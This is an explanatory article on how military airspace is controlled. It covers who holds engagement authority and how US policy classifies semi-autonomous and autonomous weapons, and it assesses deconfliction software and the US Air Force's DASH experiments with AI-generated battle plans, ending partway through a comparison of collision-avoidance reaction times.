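# Human judgement in the control of autonomous drones and weapons in shared airspace

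## How military airspace is controlled and what counts as autonomous

Airspace control means exercising delegated authority over a volume of air and everyone who flies or fires through it. Armed forces do this through procedures and coordination measures, which are published zones, routes, altitudes and lines that set out what pilots, drone crews and gunners may do in a given place. The users of airspace over a battlefield include fighters, helicopters, drones, cruise missiles, rockets and artillery shells, and often airliners and relief flights. They move at very different speeds, and many cannot see one another. People decide which of them may go where, what an unknown object on a radar screen is, and whether to shoot at it. Software now does part of this work, and some weapons can select targets without a person.

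Most public doctrine on the subject comes from the United States or NATO. Practice elsewhere may differ, and it varies within NATO too. Croatia recorded in a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) that its forces do not match the NATO structure for air operations centres and ground-based air defence.

### Who holds authority

A joint force commander leads the land, sea and air forces in an operation and is responsible for airspace control throughout its area. The commander normally gives the daily work to an airspace control authority. This is a person, usually a senior air officer, who writes the rules for using the air, runs the network of control units and reconciles competing requests. The area air defence commander, whom NATO calls the air and missile defence commander, is responsible for defending the force against aircraft and missiles.

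The two jobs conflict. Commanders can protect friendly aircraft by holding back the air defences, but NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) warns that this may let enemy aircraft and missiles get through without being fired on. Even so, one officer usually holds both posts and also commands the air component. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014), which has since been revised but is still the fullest public account, justifies this arrangement because the three functions are integral to one another. If a joint force commander assigns them to different officers, those officers have to coordinate closely.

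Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff rules, the airspace control authority may approve, amend or refuse a request for airspace, but may not approve or forbid a combat operation. If an artillery commander wants to fire through airspace that the authority has given to aircraft, and the two cannot agree, the dispute goes to the joint force commander, who must weigh the mission against the danger to the aircrews.

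Commanders delegate much of this authority. The airspace control authority assigns volumes of air to control elements, such as a ground radar unit, an airborne warning aircraft or an air support centre beside an army headquarters. The U.S. Air Force lists three tools that the area air defence commander may delegate as far down as the tactical level: warning conditions, which indicate how likely an attack is; weapons control status, which sets how freely crews may fire; and fire control orders, which direct particular engagements. Engagement authority, the right to order an attack on an aircraft, drone or missile, can therefore be held several levels below the commander who first had it.

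A host nation retains sovereign control of its airspace unless a treaty or other agreement provides otherwise, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026). Abroad, one officer often oversees both airspace control and air defense. Inside the United States, however, the civil Federal Aviation Administration typically remains the airspace control authority, while the military acts against air threats through the North American Aerospace Defense Command, according to the U.S. Air Force's advisory *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (August 2025).

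### The plan and the daily orders

The airspace control authority writes an airspace control plan, and the joint force commander approves it. The plan sets out how to recognise friendly aircraft, where civil traffic may fly, what crews do when radios or identification equipment fail, and how much risk the commander will accept for each kind of airspace user. Planners try to finish it before any fighting, because war may start without warning. The airspace control plan has to be consistent with the air defence plan, which contains the detailed procedures for engaging an enemy.

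The airspace control order applies the plan to a set period, normally 24 hours. It lists the coordination measures in force, with their boundaries and times. A brigade that wants a block of airspace for its drones the next morning sends a request up through its headquarters. Planners compare it with the other requests, resolve any conflicts and publish the resulting zone in the next order.

The air tasking order runs alongside it and assigns missions to the aircraft under the air component commander. Staff may add other flights to the order so that everyone can see them. NATO divides the cycle behind the order into six phases: strategy, target development, matching weapons and aircraft to targets, writing the order, execution, and assessment. Special instructions accompany the order in baseline, weekly and daily editions. They include details such as tanker procedures, and may also contain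 the rules of engagement and the criteria crews use to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile.

A good deal of human judgement goes into these plans before anyone sees a target. A planner who draws a corridor partly determines how a missile crew will later identify an aircraft, because NATO treats adherence to the published measures as one possible means of identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that people who misunderstand the plans, or do not follow them, create hazardous traffic and raise the risk of friendly fire.

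Daily orders have to be changed as events unfold. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) describes an American air operations centre in which one staff division resolves conflicts while the orders are being prepared and another handles changes after publication. NATO lets the airspace control authority delegate urgent changes, so that a control unit can agree them with the affected users before the formal amendment arrives.

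The U.S. Air Force similarly divides targeting into two kinds. It uses deliberate targeting when there is time to put a target into a plan or an air tasking order, and dynamic targeting when the target is identified too late for that. Dynamic targeting has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), with much less time for each. American joint doctrine usually leaves small drones out of the tasking order unless their altitude could bring them into conflict with other aircraft. The services still disagree about how to manage small drones close to the ground.

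### Positive and procedural control

Under positive control, a controller identifies, tracks and communicates with each aircraft electronically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require that the controller be able to locate and identify airspace users and talk to them continuously. The controller needs radar, data links, radios and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries aircraft and can confirm from the reply that one is friendly, but cannot by itself prove that one is hostile. With these, the controller can see two aircraft converging and direct one of them to turn away.

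Procedural control relies on orders and procedures that airspace users have agreed and received beforehand. For example, helicopters stay below a certain height and jets above it, and gunners keep their shells out of a zone until it expires. This works without anyone seeing the aircraft, as long as every user has the current order and knows their own position and the time.

Commanders generally want positive control where they can get it, since it reduces risk the most. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a continuum from uncontrolled airspace, which takes almost no resources but carries the most risk, to full positive control, which takes the most resources and carries the least risk. A standing measure such as a restricted zone takes slightly more resources than no control and removes some of the risk. Because radars and controllers are limited and mountains block coverage, planners use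 positive control where the commander will tolerate the least risk or most needs efficient use of the air, and use procedures elsewhere. Procedures suit light traffic, land combat and areas that radar does not reach.

Positive control suits some airspace users poorly wherever they are. An artillery shell, for example, cannot respond to a controller's instructions. NATO lists artillery fire and unmanned aircraft among the traffic that controllers may be unable to handle reliably all at once when volumes are high. Positive control is also vulnerable to jamming and cyberattack because it depends on sensors and links that an enemy will try to disrupt. Procedural control is less vulnerable to these attacks, so NATO and American doctrine both require a prepared way of falling back on it.

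The choice of method also affects who exercises judgement and when. Under positive control, a controller can make decisions minute by minute while watching the aircraft. Procedural control leaves most of the judgement to the planner who drew the zones the day before, and the pilot or gunner mainly has to comply. The two methods can be combined, as when a control unit with good radio contact opens and closes zones in real time.

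### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

In ordinary speech, an autonomous machine is one that runs without somebody steering it. American weapons policy uses a narrower test based on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting a target here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

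| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation | Nearest common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; some missiles allow no recall after launch | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and end an attack before damage becomes unacceptable | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without that supervision | The weapon | The definition requires none | Human out of the loop |

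Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous ones, since they need no further input to attack. The directive does not use the phrases in the last column, which come from the wider debate. A person "in the loop" has to act before the weapon attacks a target. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", the weapon attacks and no one can intervene.

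The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" do not show how much judgement a person exercises. A crew member who approves a target every two seconds from a list ranked by a computer is in the loop. An officer who spends a day deciding where a weapon may search, for what and for how long, and then cannot recall it, is out of the loop. The crew member may well have exercised no more judgement than the officer.

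The semi-autonomous category also includes weapons with a lot of automation. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach. The weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may select a group of targets, but the Department of Defense requires it to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Assigning a weapon the four tanks on a certain road meets this requirement, but telling it to attack any tank of that model does not, because the weapon would then select the targets.

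The directive classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets they chose. The classification therefore depends on how crews use the missile as well as on its design. The same missile would seem to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if a crew fired it into an area where nobody had picked out a target.

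These are one government's definitions, and other states and campaigners use different ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the American terms need an update, while people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The narrow test excludes some drones that can navigate without a human steering them. For example, a reconnaissance drone with a datalink to a crew on the ground may follow its route on autopilot until jamming cuts the link. It then flies a profile that its operators programmed beforehand, which may involve circling while it tries to regain contact, heading for another airfield or returning to base. Its navigation is autonomous in any everyday sense, but the directive does not apply because the drone is unarmed.

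If the drone carries a guided missile, the crew can watch the video, choose a truck and fire, and the missile then homes in by itself. This is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chooses the truck. If the link fails before the crew chooses, the drone returns with its missile. If engineers change the software so that the drone, once activated, searches a valley for trucks of a given type and attacks those it finds, it becomes an autonomous weapon system, even though its airframe and autopilot are the same. A crew could also fly an armed drone to the valley by hand and there switch on a weapon that selects its own targets, so that the weapon is autonomous but the flying is not.

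### Separating users, identifying objects and using force

Decisions about shared airspace fall into three kinds, and they differ in what a mistake costs and in how soon anyone notices it.

**Separating users** means deciding who may be where, and when. At worst, an error leads to a collision or a shell hitting an aircraft. Too much caution also does harm, because guns hold fire when troops need them and aircraft take longer routes. Commanders accept more risk to some users than to others. A sample NATO risk table allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system. It allows artillery trajectories as close as 1 km to a crewed military helicopter and 2 km to a crewed military aeroplane, but only if troops in contact with the enemy need immediate fire and the ground commander approves. The distance may be shorter for small drones.

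A separation error can remain in a published order for hours without causing harm until two users arrive in the same airspace at the same time. Under positive control, someone may spot the error minutes beforehand, but under procedural control the first sign may be a near miss or a collision.

**Identifying objects** means deciding whether something in the air is friendly, hostile, neutral or still unknown. Labelling a friend as hostile exposes its crew to their own side's missiles, and labelling an enemy as friendly lets it through. These errors are hard to catch because a wrong label does no damage until somebody relies on it. They may come to light only when the supposed friend attacks or the supposed enemy turns out to have been an ally. Control units that share an air picture can also pass the mistake to one another. NATO instructs operators not to rely on electronic interrogation alone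 and to seek at least one more source. Small drones are harder to identify because they are difficult to see and may give no clear radar or radio signature.

**Using force** is the decision that nobody can reverse after impact. The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders. Such an engagement may kill a friendly crew or the passengers on an airliner. Holding fire can do just as much harm when the object is a missile heading for a ship or a barracks, but that mistake becomes clear within seconds or minutes. A wrongful shot can take longer to recognise, because the firing crew sees the hit but may believe that it destroyed an enemy until a friendly aircraft fails to report. Operators of visually aimed air defence weapons normally have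 only a short time to decide, so they have little chance to discover that an unknown object is a friendly drone whose zone a planner left out of that day's order.

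## Allotting airspace and clearing fires through it

A drone's zone appears in the daily order only if someone has requested it. Army commanders have authority over the ground in their area of operations but not over the air above it, so a company that wants to watch a crossroads from a drone at 600 m has to request the airspace. Braszko and Marvel describe the American procedure in a September 2025 handbook for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the U.S. Army office that gathers experience from exercises and operations.

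### From a unit's request to the published order

The drone's operator fills in the request with the location, size and heights of the airspace block, the start and end times, and a justification that ties the flight to the commander's plan. The operator also states the type of drone, its sensors and what it will do if it loses its radio link. The battalion's operations staff collect their companies' requests and send them to the brigade's airspace cell, a small staff for air defence and aviation. The brigade passes those that need higher approval to the division. An Army liaison detachment at the air operations centre then submits them for a decision, and the approved measures go into the airspace control order. The joint orders come from a 72- or 96-hour planning cycle, so a unit that learns what it needs only the night before has to ask for an urgent change instead.

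Much of the work of checking airspace requests for conflicts is arithmetic. Two blocks of airspace conflict only if they overlap on the map, in height and in time, so a program compares three sets of limits for each pair of requests. A computer can easily check the 19,900 pairs that two hundred requests make, which would be impractical by hand. The program can also suggest fixes, such as raising one block by 300 m or starting one flight forty minutes later.

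The planner also has to judge which flights can wait. One company may want the block at dawn to look for a mortar that has been hitting its positions, while another wants it to watch a supply road. The planner has to know how badly each commander needs the imagery, and to read the justifications with some scepticism, since every unit has a reason to make its own flight sound urgent.

Many small drones never go through this process. In the handbook's sample rules, drones at treetop height usually need no prior coordination, and short-range reconnaissance drones below about 90 m fly under standing brigade rules. Their operators must bring the drone down immediately if they see a helicopter. Medium-range drones, which fly up to about 300 m, need coordination with the brigade. Long-range drones, which fly at roughly 600 to 1,200 m, also need it, preferably with at least 30 minutes' notice so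 the brigade has time to ask the division.

A brigade can also set up a zone for each battalion that stays in force around the clock. In the handbook's example, the zone runs from about 3 km behind the front line to 3 km beyond the battalion's objective, with a ceiling of about 90 m. Most short-range flights fit inside it and need no separate request, so hundreds of flights may rely on one planner's judgement of where to draw it. Operators at battalion level and below usually receive only extracts from the joint orders, because the orders are often secret. If the brigade is slow to pass on a change, operators keep flying by the old extract.

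### Zones, corridors, kill boxes and no-fire areas

A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for a particular activity, such as drone flights or refuelling, and keeps other users out or limits what they may do there. An air corridor is a route with a set width, floor and ceiling. Pilots inside it depend on the gunners having the same boundaries on their maps for the same times.

The coordinating altitude separates users and marks where control passes from one airspace control element to another. For example, an army division's staff might control the air below 3 km and an Air Force radar unit the air above it. In its August 2025 advisory on low-altitude airspace, the U.S. Air Force tells users to coordinate with the relevant control elements before they fly or fire through that altitude. The similar-sounding coordination level is the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do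 not fly. The airspace control plan specifies whether pilots must observe it or may treat it as advice.

Kill boxes and no-fire areas regulate attacks on the ground, but they also affect aircraft. A kill box is a block of air and the ground beneath it where crews may attack ground targets without checking each attack with the headquarters that set up the box. American doctrine uses a blue kill box for attacks from the air and a purple one for attacks by both aircraft and artillery, with some arrangement to keep shells and aircraft apart. Crews must still identify their targets and obey the rules of engagement. Planners could use similar boundaries to confine weapons that select their own targets.

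A no-fire area protects a piece of ground, such as a hospital or a friendly patrol's hiding place, from weapons and their effects. Shells aimed elsewhere may pass over it. The headquarters that set it up can approve an exception for a particular mission, and troops under attack from inside the area may defend themselves with the minimum force they need.

Once somebody has drawn these boundaries, software can check a route or an impact point against them almost instantly. Whoever draws them has to decide how much margin to leave. If a no-fire area ends at the hospital wall, a shell that lands 100 m off target could hit the hospital, but extending the area by a kilometre may shelter an enemy battery.

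### Changing the plan during a mission

Unplanned targets cause the most trouble. Raven (2022), a major writing at the Canadian Forces College, describes how Canadian forces handle them in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Joint Airspace Management*. Controllers must create new coordination measures and pass them to every affected user, and no aircraft may manoeuvre and no weapon may be released until those measures are in place. Raven finds the method simple but restrictive because it relies on fixed corridors, voice radio and people working out the separation themselves.

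The staff must first notice the conflict. Software can project each aircraft's path, compare it with the weapon's trajectory and flag any point where the two would come within a set distance of each other at the same time. This works only for aircraft whose positions reach the network. If an officer knows that a neighbouring battalion flies small drones that don't transmit their positions to it, the officer has to call the battalion and ask where they are.

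When two users need the same airspace, one has to move or wait. A program can rank the options by delay, fuel or distance flown. If it minimises total delay, it counts a minute's delay to a medical helicopter the same as a minute's delay to a survey drone, unless somebody has given them different weights. Those weights express a commander's priorities, and they may be wrong for a particular case, for example if the helicopter is flying back empty and the drone is the only thing watching a bridge.

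Software can do most of the work of writing the new measure. It can calculate a block that encloses the trajectory and send the block's corners, heights and times by data link. The size of the margin around the block is a judgement about risk. A wider margin displaces more aircraft and takes longer to clear. A guided weapon's flight path can take up a large volume of air, and Raven gives the example of the GBU-39, a bomb that glides to its target.

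Confirming that users have received the measure can be harder than it seems. A computer can log that a message reached each terminal, but this does not show that the pilot read it or understood which way to turn. Controllers therefore ask crews to read instructions back over the radio. If five users answer and the sixth does not, someone must decide whether to keep trying while troops wait for fire, or to shoot and accept the risk to the sixth.

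Aircraft can sometimes avoid one another at the last second, but a pilot cannot count on seeing a shell in time. Software can withhold final clearance to fire until every condition on a list is met. A commander or delegate with authority over the guns still gives the order, and clear airspace does not by itself make a target lawful or sensible.

### A shell, a helicopter and a drone

Suppose a platoon under attack asks for artillery. The guns are 15 km from the target, and a shell takes 60 seconds to reach it. The last few kilometres of the shell's path cross a block of airspace where a drone is circling near the target at 600 m and a helicopter is passing through at 100 m on its way to collect a casualty.

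Without air resistance, a shell in flight for *T* seconds climbs to a height of *gT*²/8, where *g* is 9.81 m/s², or about 4.4 km for a 60-second flight. With a coordinating altitude of 3 km, the shell would spend 34 of its 60 seconds above that altitude, in airspace that another element controls, so the division could not clear the shot alone. The shell's height *t* seconds after firing is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2. It descends through the drone's height about two seconds before impact, roughly 530 m short of the target.

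During the shell's one-minute flight, a drone at 30 m/s moves 1.8 km. A controller who knows exactly where the drone was when the gun fired, but not where it was heading, has to allow for a circle of 1.8 km radius, or about 10 km². If the last position report was already 20 seconds old, the radius grows to 2.4 km and the area to 18 km². A helicopter at 60 m/s could be anywhere within 3.6 km of its position at firing. Seeing the drone leave the crossing point as the gun fires doesn't show that the point will stay clear, because a drone flying a circle of about 290 m radius returns to its starting point in almost exactly a minute.

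The staff can separate the users by height, time or place.

| Method | What happens here | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | The helicopter crosses 3 km short of the target, where the shells are 2.8 km up. The drone has no safe height near the crossing point. | The helicopter cannot climb and stays within reach of ground fire. | The gunners change the propellant charge or the angle of fire, which moves the arc. |
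| Time | Both aircraft leave for five minutes: three of firing, one for the last shell to land and one of margin. | The casualty waits, the guns wait for the block to empty, and nobody watches where the shells land. | An aircraft comes back early or the guns fire late. |
| Place | The drone watches from 3 km to one side and the helicopter takes a route 6 km longer. | The helicopter loses 100 seconds, the drone's view is worse, and the space stays closed between shots. | The drone loses its link and flies home across the line of fire. |

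Separating aircraft from shells by height seems to restrict the helicopter least, as long as its crew stay well away from the guns and the target. A shell passes through every height up to its peak once on the way up and once on the way down, so height gives no protection close to either. Separating them by time is the most dependable method if everyone keeps to the schedule, but the drone has to leave just when the gunners need someone to correct their aim. Separating them by place suits a battle in which the guns will fire along the same line all day.

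The commander could instead move the helicopter and leave the drone. Braszko and Marvel let commanders decide which small drones need not keep clear of artillery, and ask them to weigh a possible collision against the danger of restricting operations too much. The low chance of a hit favours leaving the drone. If the drone is equally likely to be anywhere within 300 m of the crossing point, and a shell destroys it by passing within 1 m, the chance of losing it is (1/300)², or 1 in 90,000, for each shell and about 1 in 900 for a hundred shells. Shells set to burst in the air would raise that chance.

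A computer can calculate that figure once someone supplies the assumptions, but whether 1 in 900 is tolerable depends on what the drone is doing and whether the brigade has another. The same calculation would give a low probability for the helicopter too, yet the NATO sample table described earlier is stricter about crewed helicopters than about small drones. Commanders do not decide about the two aircraft on probability alone, and there seems little reason why they should.

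### Who controls the air close to the ground

Small drones have made the lowest few hundred metres of airspace a subject of dispute between the services. The U.S. Air Force's 2025 advisory objects to the terms "air littoral" and "upper tier of the land domain" for the crowded air between the troops and the coordinating altitude. It says that air and land are separate domains with distinct authorities, and that all airspace already belongs to some controller's area. A month later, the foreword to the Army handbook referred to dominating the "air ground littoral". The wording matters because a land commander could claim control of an upper layer of the land by right, whereas the airspace control authority, normally an air officer, delegates control of airspace.

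The Air Force also considers existing doctrine a sound foundation, and sees the difficulty as managing very large numbers of drones. But its advisory ends with six open questions, some of them basic. They include how planners should set the coordination level to accommodate drones and loitering munitions, how the services should define the various sizes of drone, what procedures and technology would keep all these users apart, and who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when a crewed aircraft, a drone, a loitering munition and conventional artillery come into conflict. The joint force commander can settle a dispute over the next day's plan, but can hardly resolve a conflict between a helicopter and a munition two minutes apart.

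The remaining question is whether loitering munitions, single-use armed drones that circle until a target appears, are fires or aircraft. If they count as fires, artillery staff can clear them much as they clear shells, quickly and according to the ground commander's priorities. But a shell follows a known path for about a minute, while a loitering munition that circles for half an hour at 30 m/s covers 54 km, and nobody can predict where it will turn. If it counts as an aircraft, its crew must request a block of airspace, state what the munition will do if it loses its link, and keep it at assigned heights. This would protect other airspace users, but it might take longer than the target stays in view.

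Since neither label fits the whole flight, staff could reserve a zone for the circling, as they would for an aircraft, and clear the final dive as they would a shell, though either clearance could cause delay. Braszko and Marvel largely avoid the question of labels by sorting attack drones according to size and range. They expect unit rules to cover short-range, low-flying drones, while larger systems need specific coordination. In one of their examples, a brigade sends many one-way attack drones at a valuable target and needs a special measure to protect friendly jets flying above.

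Small drones are usually left off the air tasking order. The Army generally keeps its drones under its own commanders, not the air component commander. The order's planning cycle lasts days, while a platoon may launch a drone within minutes of seeing something move. The Army also expects each manoeuvre brigade to have hundreds of drones soon. Listing 200 of them flying four times a day would add 800 entries a day to the order, for flights that mostly stay below the height of a tall building.

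Leaving these drones out keeps the order readable and makes sense for jets at 6 km. It makes much less sense for a helicopter at 50 m, because even a pilot who studies the order carefully will not learn about the drones most likely to be in the way. The pilot depends on the standing zones, the brigade's knowledge of its own units and drone operators watching for aircraft.

### Software for routes and clearances

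The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to speed up the work with a programme called ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution). DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020) announced it as a response to skies crowded with drones, crewed aircraft and missiles. The programme aims to provide a live picture of the airspace over an Army division, so that troops can fire long-range weapons while aircraft keep flying.

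DARPA (2023) reported a demonstration in a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in late 2022. An Army planning tool sent ASTARTE a request for a flight path, specifying the start and end points, altitude range and timing. ASTARTE, whose route planner Raytheon built, returned a path that ran through or around existing coordination measures and avoided friendly and enemy fire. It produced complex alternatives in seconds. DARPA gave no error rate, and aircraft in a simulation do not stray from the positions the computer gives them.

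Another trial, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, came closer to real conditions. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE*, soldiers and airmen acted as a division's air-ground centre, using a mix of simulated data and live data from a large flying exercise. They relied much less on their older systems than in previous tests and reported a better understanding of how ASTARTE carried out its tasks. The developers had worked to make the software's reasoning visible. The result is encouraging for usability, but greater reliance on the software doesn't show that it was right more often.

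The two services took ASTARTE to a larger exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Shephard Media's *US services test Raytheon ASTARTE AI-enabled software system* reported that they attacked targets there with a combination of artillery and other fires, aeroplanes and attack helicopters. ASDNews' *Raytheon Demos Critical Software System to Improve Decision* (2025) quoted an executive at Raytheon, which is selling the system, who called it an extremely valuable asset.

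The Army has developed the Realtime Airspace Management Suite, a set of commercial applications that shows flight corridors, fires and unit positions on one screen. *When Seconds Count*, a July 2026 article from DVIDS, the American military's media service, reported that the suite cut the time to resolve airspace conflicts from more than 45 minutes, for a well-trained team, to under 5. If the gain holds outside an exercise, staff would be working with much more current information, since a drone at 30 m/s covers 81 km in 45 minutes and 9 km in 5. The Army did not publish a count of missed conflicts alongside the times, and it has not yet fully integrated drones and loitering munitions into the system across the division.

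Planning staffs also lose time on dull work. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Jonathan Hudgins of Google called the manual data entry, slides and repeated drafts in the 72-hour tasking cycle a good target for AI. Hudgins has a commercial interest in that view, but such help would leave decisions about priority and risk with the planners.

Raven went further in 2022 and proposed a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to generate coordination measures as the situation changes. People would step in only in exceptional cases. Raven still expected technical and ethical limits to prevent full automation, and cited research by Mollinga and van Hoof. They trained a network to manage air traffic in three dimensions and found that it did worse as traffic grew denser, which is when controllers most need help.

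### The DASH experiments

The fullest public figures on AI-generated plans come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments have mainly covered wider battle management, so they provide little direct evidence about clearing artillery fire past helicopters, but they do show what happens when officers have to check plans that software proposes. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, in 2025, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

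DASH-2, held in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Henley gives the official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Six industry teams and one military team watched crews work without machine help and had two weeks to build tools for them. The organisers then compared people working alone with people using the software. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley reports that the tools were about as accurate as people.

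Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss that error because the rest of the plan may be sensible. Claude partly blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to improve, but he still wanted a person to decide at some point that the plan was right.

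The Air Force reported that about 70% of one DASH-2 tool's recommendations were valid and the other 30% were unusable. Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90%, which means that one oversight had spoiled a fifth or more of the output. The number of solutions also makes them hard to review. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems come to 300 each, and an officer who spent ten seconds on every one would need 50 minutes per problem. In practice the officer would look at only the handful that the software had ranked highest, leaving much of the judgement to the ranking.

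DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British participants and harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or finding new bases for aircraft. This time the software did much better than people. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. The tools could produce a plan in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

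The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage, as Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, some of which people forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written guidance so that its software could process it. The 97% figure is also only for the best tool, and the Air Force did not publish figures for the others.

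Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The programme also counts 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out, and generating courses of action is only one of them. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example, and staff introduced its effects by hand. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more, but described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

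The human score is still not good despite these caveats, because people in wars also face unfamiliar problems while tired. A commander could reasonably prefer a tool that produces bad plans 3% of the time to a staff that does so 52% of the time. But the two may make different kinds of mistakes. A colleague may easily spot an overloaded planner's mistake, while a program can repeat a subtle one in every plan until somebody finds the cause.

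In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools, including one that identified what was happening, one that matched forces to it and one that generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now finish five or six. Ohlund said analysis was still under way and did not say what share of the plans were unusable. That share will matter more here than in the earlier experiments, because errors accumulate along a chain of tools. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a later round in which a Space Force officer led the crew and researchers measured workload,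 but it has no accuracy figures either.

At the February 2026 panel, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that if the tools become too complex too quickly, people lose the intuition to tell whether an output makes sense for the input. Shannon Pallone, who oversees the Space Force's battle management programmes, said her team had to take the automation out of one system because battle managers could not understand how it had reached its answers, and so could not defend a recommendation to their commanders. She said automation can go back in once the people using it can explain the factors behind its answer.

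## Keeping aircraft and drones from colliding

Officers in the DASH experiments had minutes to check plans that software had produced in seconds, but a pilot on a collision course with another aircraft may have less than half a minute to notice, decide and turn. Civil aviation has worked on this problem for decades and has given software a larger share of the decision than military planning staffs have. Most of the evidence therefore comes from civil flying and only partly applies to a battlefield.

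### Layers of separation

Planners provide the first layer of protection by separating flight paths. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eastbound aircraft flying at odd altitudes and westbound ones at even altitudes. Military zones and corridors also separate aircraft. If two planned paths still cross, a controller's instructions provide the second layer.

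At closer range, pilots are supposed to remain well clear of one another by noticing other aircraft early enough to pass at a comfortable distance with a gentle change of course. The last layer is an abrupt manoeuvre in the final minute before a possible collision. Nobody weighs the importance of either flight at that stage, because planners decide which mission has priority.

After two collisions over California, in 1978 and 1986, American regulators required large airliners to carry an independent system for this last layer. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries transponders, which are radios on nearby aircraft that reply with an identity and a height. If a collision looks likely, TCAS gives the pilot an advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend at a certain rate.

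Worldwide jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the rate of mid-air collisions between airliners has fallen almost a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues attribute the fall partly to TCAS and partly to better radar, procedures and training. American light aircraft, few of which have such equipment, collide about once in 4 million hours. They also spend more time near busy small airfields where pilots separate themselves by eye, so the difference in collision rates may not be due to the equipment alone.

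### What see and avoid asks of a pilot

Under the "see and avoid" rule, pilots must look out for other aircraft and steer around them whenever the weather allows, even if a controller is also handling the flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) explains why this is difficult. The eye can identify objects only within a cone of about 10 to 15 degrees, and takes a second or two to refocus from the instruments to the distance. An aircraft on a collision course also hardly moves across the windscreen. It stays a dot for a long time and then suddenly grows, so a pilot can mistake it for an insect on the glass until it is too late.

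The FAA estimates that a pilot's aircraft begins to manoeuvre 12.5 seconds after another aircraft comes into view. The figure comes from U.S. Navy safety data that Canadian accident investigators had cited. The pilot takes about a second to see the object and recognise it as an aircraft, 5 seconds to realise that it is on a collision course and 4 to decide which way to turn. The pilot's muscular reaction and the aircraft's lag take the remaining 2.4 seconds.

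Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 5 km apart and closing at 250 m/s, which gives them 20 seconds before they collide. A pilot who spots the other aircraft at once and needs the full 12.5 seconds has 7.5 seconds left to move out of the way. A remote pilot also has to wait for the picture to arrive and the command to travel back. These delays vary widely, and the table assumes they total 2 seconds. It also assumes the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* until it is climbing at 7.6 m/s, the 1,500 ft a minute of a basic TCAS climb.

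| | Pilot on board | Remote pilot | Software on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the aircraft moves | 12.5 s | 14.5 s | 2 s (aircraft lag only) |
| Time left | 7.5 s | 5.5 s | 18 s |
| Distance still between the aircraft | 1,875 m | 1,375 m | 4,500 m |
| Height gained by the time they meet | 45 m | 30 m | 125 m |

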